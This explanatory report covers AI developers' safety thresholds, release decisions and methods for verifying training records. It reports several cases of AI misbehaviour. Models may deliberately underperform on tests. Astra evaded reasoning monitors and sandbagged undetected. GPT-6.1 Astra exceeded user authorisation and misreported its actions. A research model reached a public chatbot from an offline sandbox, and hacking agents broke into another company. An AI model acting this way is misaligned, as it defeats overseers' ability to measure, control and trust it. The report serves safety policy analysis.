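Capability tests have the same weakness, since a model could deliberately do badly if it suspects it is being tested. Some biology scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were slightly lower than an earlier model's, and thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worried that Astra might have underperformed on purpose. The lower scores could also be noise.

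Two remedies follow from the formula. Developers can make tests realistic enough that models suspect a test no more often during testing than during real use, though OpenAI warns that an environment that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Developers can also train models to behave the same whether or not they suspect a test, and check this by varying what they tell the model about its situation. OpenAI also monitors models in real use and has other AI agents search for failures. Real use provides the most relevant evidence, but much of it arrives after the release decision.

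Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that nothing was real. Hsu and Arnesen's results support this advice. Their models also suspected tests in some real cases, so a model that behaves recklessly whenever it thinks it is in a simulation will sometimes behave recklessly in real situations.

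### "Not reached" and "not ruled out"

A developer that finds no failures in 20 tests has not shown that the model meets a limit of 1 in 20, because the upper bound on the failure rate is still 14%. It can say only that it did not observe a breach. Tests of abilities can be inconclusive in the same way. In the example with a threshold at 80, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that a model scoring 60 has not reached the threshold, but a model scoring 70 may or may not have.

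What happens to the model that scores 70 depends on the developer's default. If the developer adds safeguards only when it has shown that a model is over the threshold, it has little reason to test thoroughly, because weak tests seldom show that. If it adds them unless it can show that the model is under the threshold, as OpenAI has sometimes done, better tests can save it money. For example, a model that fails 1 time in 100 is far more likely to pass the 181-question test than the 59-question test, while a model at the limit is no more likely to pass.

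A developer that wrongly treats a model as over the threshold loses money and time, and its users lose some useful answers. The harm from wrongly clearing a model falls mostly on the public. Suppose unneeded safeguards would cost £10 million and a missed threshold would cause £1 billion of harm on average. Adding the safeguards is worthwhile whenever the probability that the model is over the threshold exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1%. A developer that counted only its own losses, and would bear only £50 million of the harm, would wait until the probability exceeded 10/60, or about 17%.

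This probability also depends on how likely the model was to be over the threshold before testing, so a 95% bound alone does not provide it. Suppose every model fails either 1 time in 20, which is too often, or 1 time in 100, which is acceptable. On the 181-question test, 5% of the bad models and 96% of the good ones pass. If half of all models are bad, about 5% of those that pass are bad, but if nine in ten are bad, about a third of those that pass are. As models become more capable and so more likely to have a dangerous ability, passing the same test gives less assurance that they are safe.

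## What have companies done when a model reached a threshold?

When tests can't show whether a model is dangerous, the company's leaders still have to decide what to do with it. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let leaders consider what rivals have released, and Anthropic's also tells them to weigh the model's benefits. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards, delayed models and shelved one. Anthropic also withdrew its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind.

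### How rivals enter the decision

Google treats what comparable public models already allow as one factor among several. OpenAI was more specific in its April 2025 announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than that developer's.

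Anthropic requires extra approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, when the case for a model rests heavily on marginal risk. Since April 2026 the trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes. The protection this gives depends on the trust's independence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the company's stock-market filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

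These clauses are sensible because if a rival's model already answers a dangerous question for anyone who asks, refusing to answer it protects almost nobody. But if two companies both reason this way, they can end up with weaker safeguards than either wanted.

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe rises by 10 in 10,000 if either of two companies releases a new model, and by 11 in 10,000 if both do. Each release would bring £5 billion in benefits, and both companies would give up £10 trillion to avoid a catastrophe. Each company then faces this choice:

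| | If the rival withholds | If the rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Risk added by the company's own release | 10 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Value of that risk | £10 billion | £1 billion |
| Benefit of its own release | £5 billion | £5 billion |
| Better choice | Withhold | Release |

If both companies release, the total risk costs £11 billion and the benefits are only £10 billion, so both would have preferred that neither released. Neither has misjudged the risk or cared too little about it. If each trusted the other to withhold, neither would have a reason to release, so a promise binding both would solve the problem.

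A company that only expects its rival to release will make the same choice as one whose rival already has. OpenAI's clause guards against this by requiring the company to confirm that the risk has changed before it adjusts anything. Still, if every developer promised only to stay more protective than the least careful one, a single careless release could loosen all the others' safeguards. The condition about overall risk should prevent that, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the condition.

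### An exchange rate nobody has published

A company that releases a model because its benefits justify its risks is applying a rule of this form:

release if benefits > λ × added chance of catastrophe

Here λ is the benefit the company would give up to avoid a catastrophe that was otherwise certain. In the example, it is £10 trillion. It corresponds to the safety weight in training, with benefits in place of return and the chance of catastrophe in place of safety cost. The company may never have worked out a value for λ, but each decision it makes puts a bound on λ.

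Suppose a company releases a model that brings £2 billion in benefits and adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Its λ is then at most £20 trillion. It withholds a second model that would have brought £3 billion and added a 2 in 10,000 chance, so its λ is at least £15 trillion. A year later it releases a third that brings £1 billion and adds a 1 in 10,000 chance. Its λ has now fallen to £10 trillion or less, even if its written policy hasn't changed.

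If, as the company might reply, it judges each case on its merits and has never used one rate for all of them, it is getting a poor return on the risks it takes. Releasing two models like the third would bring in £2 billion, while releasing the one it withheld would have brought in £3 billion for the same total risk.

Outsiders can seldom do this calculation for a real decision, because it requires numbers for both the risk and the benefit. For example, OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring system used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored, but gave no figure for how much risk the system removed. Anthropic says its Risk Reports quantify risk, but a reader would also need the benefits in comparable units.

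### Stronger protections before anyone was sure

In February 2025, safety staff at Anthropic warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people might be able to use Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make biological weapons. The model was about to launch, and rivals were hurrying to release theirs. Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg.

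Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model that crossed the threshold for such weapons needed the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). If those protections weren't ready, Anthropic had to find a stopgap, such as weakening the model or postponing its release. Amodei delayed the launch for further tests. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei later called the delay "painful".

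In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model was over the threshold, though it had not established that it was. The protections included classifiers, which are programs that screen questions and answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic later wrote that the protections had proved feasible at a reasonable cost to the company.

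On 14 May, shortly before the activation, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the attackers it must withstand. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor. But employees with legitimate access are among the harder attackers to stop from stealing a model, so the change may have made the standard noticeably easier to meet at the time Anthropic had to meet it.

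A smaller precedent came in 2024, when Anthropic finished a round of tests three days past its three-month deadline and then lengthened the interval between tests to six months. It explained that rushed testing reveals less of what a model can do, which is true, but longer intervals also give a model more time to improve unnoticed.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that policy with one without that promise. No model had triggered a pause, but two weeks earlier Anthropic had admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research.

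Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

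Governments had also moved slowly, and Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would help persuade them to act. Finally, one company might not be able to build the safeguards that the old policy would have required for more capable models. Anthropic cited RAND, which says that security good enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

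Only the last of these reasons explains why Anthropic had to drop the promise. Ambiguous tests are a reason to default to caution, which Anthropic had already done for Claude Opus 4 and considered a reasonable burden. Slow governments are a reason to press them harder. But if a threshold requires safeguards that nobody can build, a company that keeps its promise must stop, perhaps for years, while others continue. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but chose not to because this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

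The new policy replaces some hard commitments with public goals that Anthropic grades itself on. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. This gives outsiders less assurance than a promise to pause would, since Anthropic would break no rule by never pausing.

*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, notes that investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion when it made the promise and at $380 billion when the company withdrew it. The post concedes that this doesn't prove money drove the change, and it accepts the company's logic. It criticizes Anthropic for keeping the promise only until doing so became a disadvantage.

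### OpenAI's first model at Critical

If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development as well as before release. An internal group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's tool use.

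OpenAI already had reason to be cautious because AI agents taking a hacking test had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI had stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the break-in. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold. Among other things, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack that took control of the computer. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after its first warning. It initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

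OpenAI could point to improvements over its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol, and other safeguards were in place in case Astra failed to refuse. In simulations designed to draw a model into attacking the surrounding systems instead of solving its task, Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

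However, OpenAI also relied on monitors that read Astra's written reasoning, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the monitors had become less reliable. Astra was less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that it had mostly seen this when it instructed the model to evade monitoring. Because OpenAI has never said how small a risk counts as "sufficiently" minimized, nobody outside the company can tell whether this mixed evidence met its standard.

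### A model held back for other reasons

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and did not always report its actions accurately. OpenAI did not attribute the decision to a capability threshold. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and communicating with users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

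Jain also said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was better at persisting with difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to choose between persistence and a lower risk of unauthorised actions. Developers make this choice in training when they set a safety weight, and OpenAI made it again at release, after seeing the trained model. OpenAI has not published its threshold, so the decision shows that it would hold back a release for safety, but not how unsafe a model has to be.

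In a separate case on 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. If this alert had top priority, they stopped the run about two hours late. OpenAI then halted training, tests and tool use with its most powerful models until it had added further precautions.

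### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is a doubling in the speed of progress, whether observed or expected. In August 2026 Anthropic said that it did not believe its models had reached this point, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

Anthropic's position changed as it prepared to go public. In a filing of 2 November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the criteria (Pearl, *Anthropic Says Its Recursive Self-Improvement Alarm Has Been Triggered*, 2026). It also acknowledged that it had once failed to notice in time that its research had sped up greatly (凤凰网, *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前*, 2026). By the amended filing of 10 November, it considered the threshold met (Playtech, *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială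 capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*). It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Between the two filings, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR commented that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

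Whether Cotra was right may depend on which rate current progress is compared with. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before, it would have been 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI has made it only about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's policy requires a doubling relative to the rate it would otherwise expect, as well as relative to past progress, so the central estimate could be above or below the threshold.

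Anthropic's threshold also covers expected progress, so the company could act without settling this question. Acting this way was more cautious than waiting for proof, and it also meant Anthropic didn't have to say that its current models had crossed the line or that its August assessment had been wrong.

Anthropic planned to make its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, by the time it reached this threshold. The 2 November filing also said that Anthropic was considering a policy change that would add a requirement near a threshold, to ensure that humans stay in control of building its most advanced models.

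On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that the delay would be longer if he was not satisfied by January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes him as calling six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's progress really has doubled in speed, the company now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it did in three months a year earlier.

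The delay may have cost less than that suggests. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose 15.9% that day. Other news may have moved the price, but investors do not seem to have punished the company for the delay.

Amodei made the announcement in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find this out. Without a test for this, the promise is much weaker than the one Anthropic withdrew in February.

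### The US government's part

The US government made some of the decisions about model access in 2026. It restricted access in June, and it has a pre-release review whose criteria it has not published. Without the criteria, developers can't prepare a model to meet the threshold, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats developers alike, though secrecy may keep useful information from attackers.

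OpenAI decided to delay the release of its Astra model. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI also said it would have government agencies test the model.

Amodei wants the law to go much further. In his November essay, he calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He also proposes blocking the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A law like that would bind rivals too, which is what the two companies in the £5 billion example needed.

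### Do thresholds loosen as models approach them?

Critics think companies keep their rules only while doing so requires little sacrifice. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement whose signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the withdrawn promise to pause.

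The companies reply that one developer's restraint achieves little if the others carry on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In June 2026 Anthropic asked AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*).

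If the critics are right, we would expect companies to weaken their rules as their models get close to triggering them. If the companies' reply is the whole explanation, they would keep the safeguards they can afford and avoid costly steps that their rivals don't take.

| Decision | Did the company ease its rule? | Did it accept a cost that rivals had not? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Slightly, on insiders | Yes, a moderate one |
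| Anthropic's new policy, February 2026 | Yes | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | No, but the standard for safeguards was vague | Yes, several weeks of delays |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unknown, as the bar is unpublished | Yes, a planned launch |
| Anthropic's research threshold, November 2026 | No, and it considered adding a requirement | Yes, at least six weeks |

The withdrawal of the pause promise fits both accounts. Anthropic weakened its rule as its models became more capable, because keeping the rule when competitors did not would have put the company at too great a disadvantage. The change to the insider rule fits the critics' account better, because Anthropic was about to apply the rule and did not cite competition as the reason for easing it.

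The GPT-6 Astra case is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' account. OpenAI did not change its definition of Critical when the model met it, and it applied the label itself even though this delayed the release. But its standard for safeguards is unwritten, so OpenAI could have relaxed it without outsiders noticing. OpenAI has said that its revised framework will build on the current one, and critics can check this once the new thresholds are public.

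The delays also count against the companies' argument for not slowing down alone. In October, thezvi read Anthropic's stock-market filing as saying that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but a month later Anthropic delayed its next model alone. OpenAI had twice held back a model without waiting for its rivals. A company can evidently show some restraint by itself. However, the delays both companies announced lasted only weeks, and Amodei says the leading American companies can be a few months apart. Anthropic's old promise could have required a pause long enough to lose that lead, and neither company has yet accepted a delay of that length.

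## Can a developer document the weight it used, and prove the record true?

If a delivery company reports only that its robot's safety weight was 0.8, readers learn almost nothing about the robot. A weight of 0.8 may be strict or lax, depending on how the company scores parcels and close passes and whether its software rescales the scores. Readers can interpret the weight only if the company also publishes the other settings that affect the trade-off between delivery and safety, and what happened when it tried other weights.

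### What the record has to contain

A short record for the delivery robot might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Return | 1 point per parcel, averaged per day |
| Safety cost | 1 unit each time the robot passes within half a metre of a pedestrian, as measured by its own cameras |
| Rescaling of scores | None |
| Weight on return | 1 |
| Safety weight (λ) | 0.8 from start to finish |
| Other penalties | None |
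| Training data | 10,000 simulated days in one city centre, all dry |
| Later training | None |
| Results at λ = 0.5 | 20 parcels, 6 close passes |
| Results at λ = 0.8 | 18 parcels, 3 close passes |
| Results at λ = 1.5 | 16 parcels, 1 close pass |

The results are the most useful part because they show what the weight did. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 prevented three close passes, but the company delivered two fewer parcels a day. A reader who thinks 0.8 is too low can also see how a higher weight would have affected deliveries. For a real system, each result should be an average over several seeds, reported with the spread.

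The record should include the weight on return because some methods make all the weights add up to 1. In Girgis and colleagues' method, for example, a safety weight of 0.8 leaves 0.2 for reward, so one unit of cost cancels four units of reward. At a safety weight of 0.9, it would cancel nine. These units are normalised, so the record must also explain the normalisation. If the developer used an adaptive multiplier, the record must include the cost limit, the step size and the value of λ in every round. The final value alone could be misleading, since the multiplier in the four-policy example switches between 2.45 and 2.55 forever.

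*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) provides a template for such records, with questions for designers to answer and to revisit after release. The questions include whether they scaled several terms into a single objective, and "how was the scaling decided?" Others cover how they measure each part of the reward, whether they filter or reweight the data, and whether details such as normalisation have a surprisingly strong effect. The template also includes a log of changes. It has no explicit question about results at other weights, but it does include a comparison, where applicable, with the behaviour that other specifications would have produced. Gilbert and colleagues filled in the template for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, with help from its designers, and for systems that play games, recommend films and control traffic.

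### What developers disclose

Researchers often publish their safety weights. For example, Pandit and colleagues reported the λ of 20 in their main experiments, and Zhu and colleagues gave the formula that combined their two scores. A few developers release nearly everything. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) published the data and code for a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, along with a copy of the model saved every 100 training steps. The model only learned to predict text, so it had no safety weight, but if it had used one, anyone could have found it in the code.

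Large commercial developers disclose much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because the researchers had made some indicators more demanding. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored nothing for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, according to the project's summary page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Companies that withhold this information seem unlikely to publish λ.

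The index doesn't cover λ either. One indicator is whether a company discloses its risk thresholds. Another is whether it clearly describes what each stage of training aims to achieve, which a company could probably satisfy by writing that it rewards helpful answers and penalises harmful ones. No indicator on training or on the model requires a company to disclose how heavily it weighs one against the other.

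European law comes closer. *Article 53* of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep a technical file containing at least the information listed in Annex XI. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless their models pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form for this file. On the form, developers describe the main steps of training, including "what the model is designed to optimise for" and, where applicable, "the relevance of different parameters".

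A regulator could read that as a request for λ, but a company could plausibly leave it out, because "parameters" often means the numbers a model learns and the recommended length for the whole answer is only about 400 words. The form's sample answer includes training on human preferences "to align the model with human values" but no weights.

The public won't see the answer. The form marks it for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, who receive it only if the AI Office requests it and must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on the model do not automatically receive it. Signatories must keep old versions of the file for ten years after a model goes on the market, so a regulator investigating an accident could look up what the developer wrote at the time.

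Anthropic's policy allows it to remove details of its training methods from the public version of a Risk Report. Anthropic promises to note each redaction and try to justify it briefly, but the policy does not require a Risk Report to include safety weights.

### Working the weight out from behaviour

If a developer doesn't publish its weight, outsiders can try to infer it from what the system does. Suppose they see the four-policy system follow policy B. They can conclude that λ was between 2/3 and 2.5 only if they also know the returns and costs of policies A and C, which the developer never released. If the developer recorded each unit of cost as ten, the same behaviour implies a λ between 0.067 and 0.25. If it multiplied the rewards by ten instead, the range is 6.7 to 25. The developer may not have used a fixed weight at all, because a cost limit of 2 also produces B.

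Watching the system on more tasks can narrow the range. Suppose the developer used the same weight on a second task, where the system's behaviour is best only at weights between 1.5 and 4. To fit both tasks, λ must be between 1.5 and 2.5. This works only if the developer kept the same units for both tasks and training found the best policy each time.

With language models, other settings can hide the weight completely. In Nguyen and colleagues' formulation, the best policy depends on the ratio of the safety penalty to the weight on drift from the starting model. Doubling both leaves the share of unsafe answers unchanged if safe and unsafe answers are equally helpful. An outsider who could test the model before and after training might work out the ratio, but not the two numbers.

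Outsiders can more easily measure the exchange rate that the finished system follows. They could, for example, give the robot a choice of routes and count the parcels it gives up to avoid a close pass. That rate may differ from λ because of rescaling or imperfect training, but it is also more useful than λ to someone who wants to know how safe the robot is.

### Fixing the record with a hash

A developer that does publish a record could have changed it after an accident. Cryptographic hashes make such a change detectable. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing one character in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The developer publishes the fingerprint during training and the file later. Anyone can then hash the file and check that the result matches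 the published fingerprint.

The developer should add a long random number to a short file before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider who suspected that the file contained only a weight could hash all 10,000 values from 0.01 to 100 in steps of 0.01 and see which one matched.

For a long training run, the developer can log every step and include the previous entry's fingerprint, or hash, in each new entry. A change to any entry then alters every later fingerprint, so publishing the last one makes any later change to the log detectable. Hashing a log takes little computing power and works for a model of any size.

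The hash shows that nobody has edited the log since the hash was published, but it doesn't show that the log was accurate. A developer that trained with a λ of 0.5 could write 0.8 in every entry from the start.

With an adaptive multiplier, an auditor can at least check the log for consistency, because each λ is calculated from the previous λ, the cost and the step size. If λ was 2.45, cost was one unit over the limit and the step size was 0.1, the next entry must be 2.55. This check would catch a careless forgery, but a developer could still pass it by inventing costs that fit the logged λ values.

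### Re-running parts of the training

To find out whether a log is true, an auditor can repeat some of the training and compare the results. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, built a system for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a language model. It works in five stages:

1. The two sides fix the settings and the data, and publish fingerprints of them.
2. The company trains the model, logs every step and regularly saves the complete state of the training, including its random-number generator.
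3. The company seals the log with a final fingerprint.
4. The auditor picks steps at random. The company must not be able to predict the choice, or it could train honestly on those steps alone.
5. The auditor loads the last saved state before each chosen step, repeats the training from there and checks that the results match the log.

If a company has cheated on only a few steps, the auditor may miss them. If the auditor checks ten of 200 steps, the chance of picking at least one altered step is 5% when one was altered and 41% when ten were. A false λ is easier to catch if the company used it throughout, since every step is then wrong.

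But replaying a step can expose a false λ only if λ affected that step. If none of the step's answers had a safety cost, λ was multiplied by zero, and the replay will match even if the recorded λ is false. If 1% of steps include an answer with a safety cost, ten random checks have only about a 10% chance of including one of those steps. The auditor should therefore choose mostly steps with recorded costs, and some others in case the company hid costs by logging them as zero.

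Xia and colleagues also choose more of the steps that look unusual in the log. Across three training runs of a seven-billion-parameter model, their group of unusual steps contained 9 of 15 steps with a wrong learning rate, but only 1 of 15 with a skipped update. On a smaller model, this method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with wrong learning rates, but took 38% longer than choosing steps evenly in a test with skipped updates. The researchers used their knowledge of which steps they had altered to decide how many to check, but a real auditor would not have that knowledge.

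Replay can take a lot of computation, because the auditor has to start from a saved state. If the company saves one every 20 steps, checking a random step means repeating 10.5 steps of training on average. Checking ten random steps separately then means repeating about 105 steps, more than half of a 200-step run. Saving more often reduces this computation but takes more storage.

A replay of the training can also fail to match an honest record. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example where the same calculation yields 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. Over a whole training run, such differences can produce a noticeably different model. An auditor who allows for them may also miss small acts of cheating.

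Donaghy and colleagues solved this for Open-1B by making every type of chip do each calculation in the same order, which slows training somewhat. Anyone can repeat a training step on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip or an Apple computer and get exactly the same digits. No single volunteer could afford to repeat the whole run, so the developers want many people to check different steps. Every step needs checking because a few poisoned examples, which random checks could easily miss, can give a model a hidden flaw.

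Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. A safety weight usually acts in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training examples. The auditor would therefore have to reproduce the model's answers as well as the reward and cost scores that other models gave them. The auditor would also need access to the model and its data, which a company may not want to give to outsiders.

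### Secure hardware

Some chips contain a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Before running a program there, the chip takes the program's fingerprint. Afterward, it signs a statement of the fingerprint and the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor can check the signature and confirm that the fingerprint matches the published training code. If that code sets λ to 0.8 and the whole run took place inside sealed areas, the auditor knows that training used 0.8, without seeing the data or the finished model.

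The auditor has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted a key or found a way to interfere with the chip. In large training runs, the protection also has to cover thousands of chips and the links between them. A developer can reduce this burden by protecting only the checks. AFTUNE, another 2026 system, combines secure hardware with the replay of sampled steps, according to Xia and colleagues.

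### Proofs that reveal nothing else

To make a zero-knowledge proof, the developer writes the training calculation as a huge set of equations, then uses its secret numbers to produce a short file. Anyone can use the file to check that the developer knows numbers that satisfy all the equations, without learning the numbers. Cheating would require breaking the underlying cryptography, so nobody has to trust a chip maker or an auditor with access to the model.

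A developer could prove that its λ was at least 0.8 without revealing the exact value. It would first publish fingerprints of its data and finished model, as in ZKAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). It would then prove that training on those data with a λ of at least 0.8 produced that model.

The difficulty is the amount of computing, because the equations have to cover every operation in every step. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, collected the costs of earlier systems, including ZKAudit and a system called Kaizen. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a much lower cost per step by proving only LoRA updates. At these rates, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take:

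| What the developer trains | Time to prove one step | Time to prove 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with 10.1 million parameters (Kaizen) | 882 seconds | 102 days |
| Image classifier with 3.5 million parameters (ZKAudit) | 328 seconds | 38 days |
| LoRA add-on for a language model, smaller of two sizes | 16.8 seconds | 2 days |

A laptop can verify the final proof for the LoRA run in about a fifth of a second. Two days of proving may be acceptable for a small fine-tuning job, but at these rates, proving the full training of a large model would take far too long. Reinforcement learning would again add the work of generating and scoring answers.

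### What a proven weight leaves open

Suppose the delivery company proves that it used a λ of 0.8. Its record says that the robot's cameras measure close passes, but the cameras miss one in five. In training, they record 4.8 close passes a day for fast driving, 2.4 for medium and 0.8 for slow. The scores are 16.16, 16.08 and 15.36, so the robot learns to drive fast. It makes six close passes a day instead of the three it would have made with perfect cameras. The proof is still valid, because the company did use 0.8 and did the arithmetic correctly, but it doesn't show what effect that weight had on the robot's driving.

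The same gap exists for a chatbot whose cost model scores harm incorrectly. The proof may also cover only one stage of training, and the developer may have trained the model further for helpfulness afterward. People who use a model over the internet can't tell whether it is the one in the proof unless the company also proves which model produced each answer.

A developer can instead prove something about the weight's effect. In Liang and colleagues' method, the auditor chooses a measure and an acceptable range for the score. The developer then publishes a cryptographic commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one model. The auditor chooses the test passages only after that, and the developer proves what score the committed model gets on them without revealing the model. The developer can't tune the model to the test because it doesn't know the passages until the model is fixed.

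This avoids proving any of the training, so the computation needed doesn't depend on how long training took. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters takes 131 seconds for a passage of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. They added up separately timed parts of the calculation rather than timing one complete proof. Committing to the model takes roughly another half hour, but the developer has to do it only once.

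If each passage needed its own proof, a test of 1,000 passages would take about 36 hours. The measure is also narrow. For example, it can show the probability the model assigns to a written refusal after a dangerous request, but not how the model behaves in a long conversation with a determined attacker. The proof applies to a copy of the model with rounded numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

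### Showing that a threshold did not move

A company that sets a threshold after seeing the test results can always choose one that its model passes. To show that it set the threshold beforehand, a company can write down the test, the threshold and what it will do if the model fails, and publish the document with an independent timestamp before testing begins. If publishing the test questions would let people train models on them, the company can publish a cryptographic hash of the document before testing and the document itself afterwards.

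For public policies, an honest list of changes already provides much of the record outsiders need. Anthropic's policy had nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The company promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record what changed. This let outsiders see that it had narrowed its security standard shortly before activating the standard for Claude Opus 4. Readers can tell from a dated record that a rule changed, but they still have to judge whether the company had a good reason.

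Fingerprints would help more with criteria that companies keep private. For example, a blogger asked what feasibility score would have changed Anthropic's verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2's biological plans. If Anthropic had written down a cut-off and published the document's fingerprint before the test, it could have answered by releasing the document, which would also have shown that it didn't choose the number afterwards.

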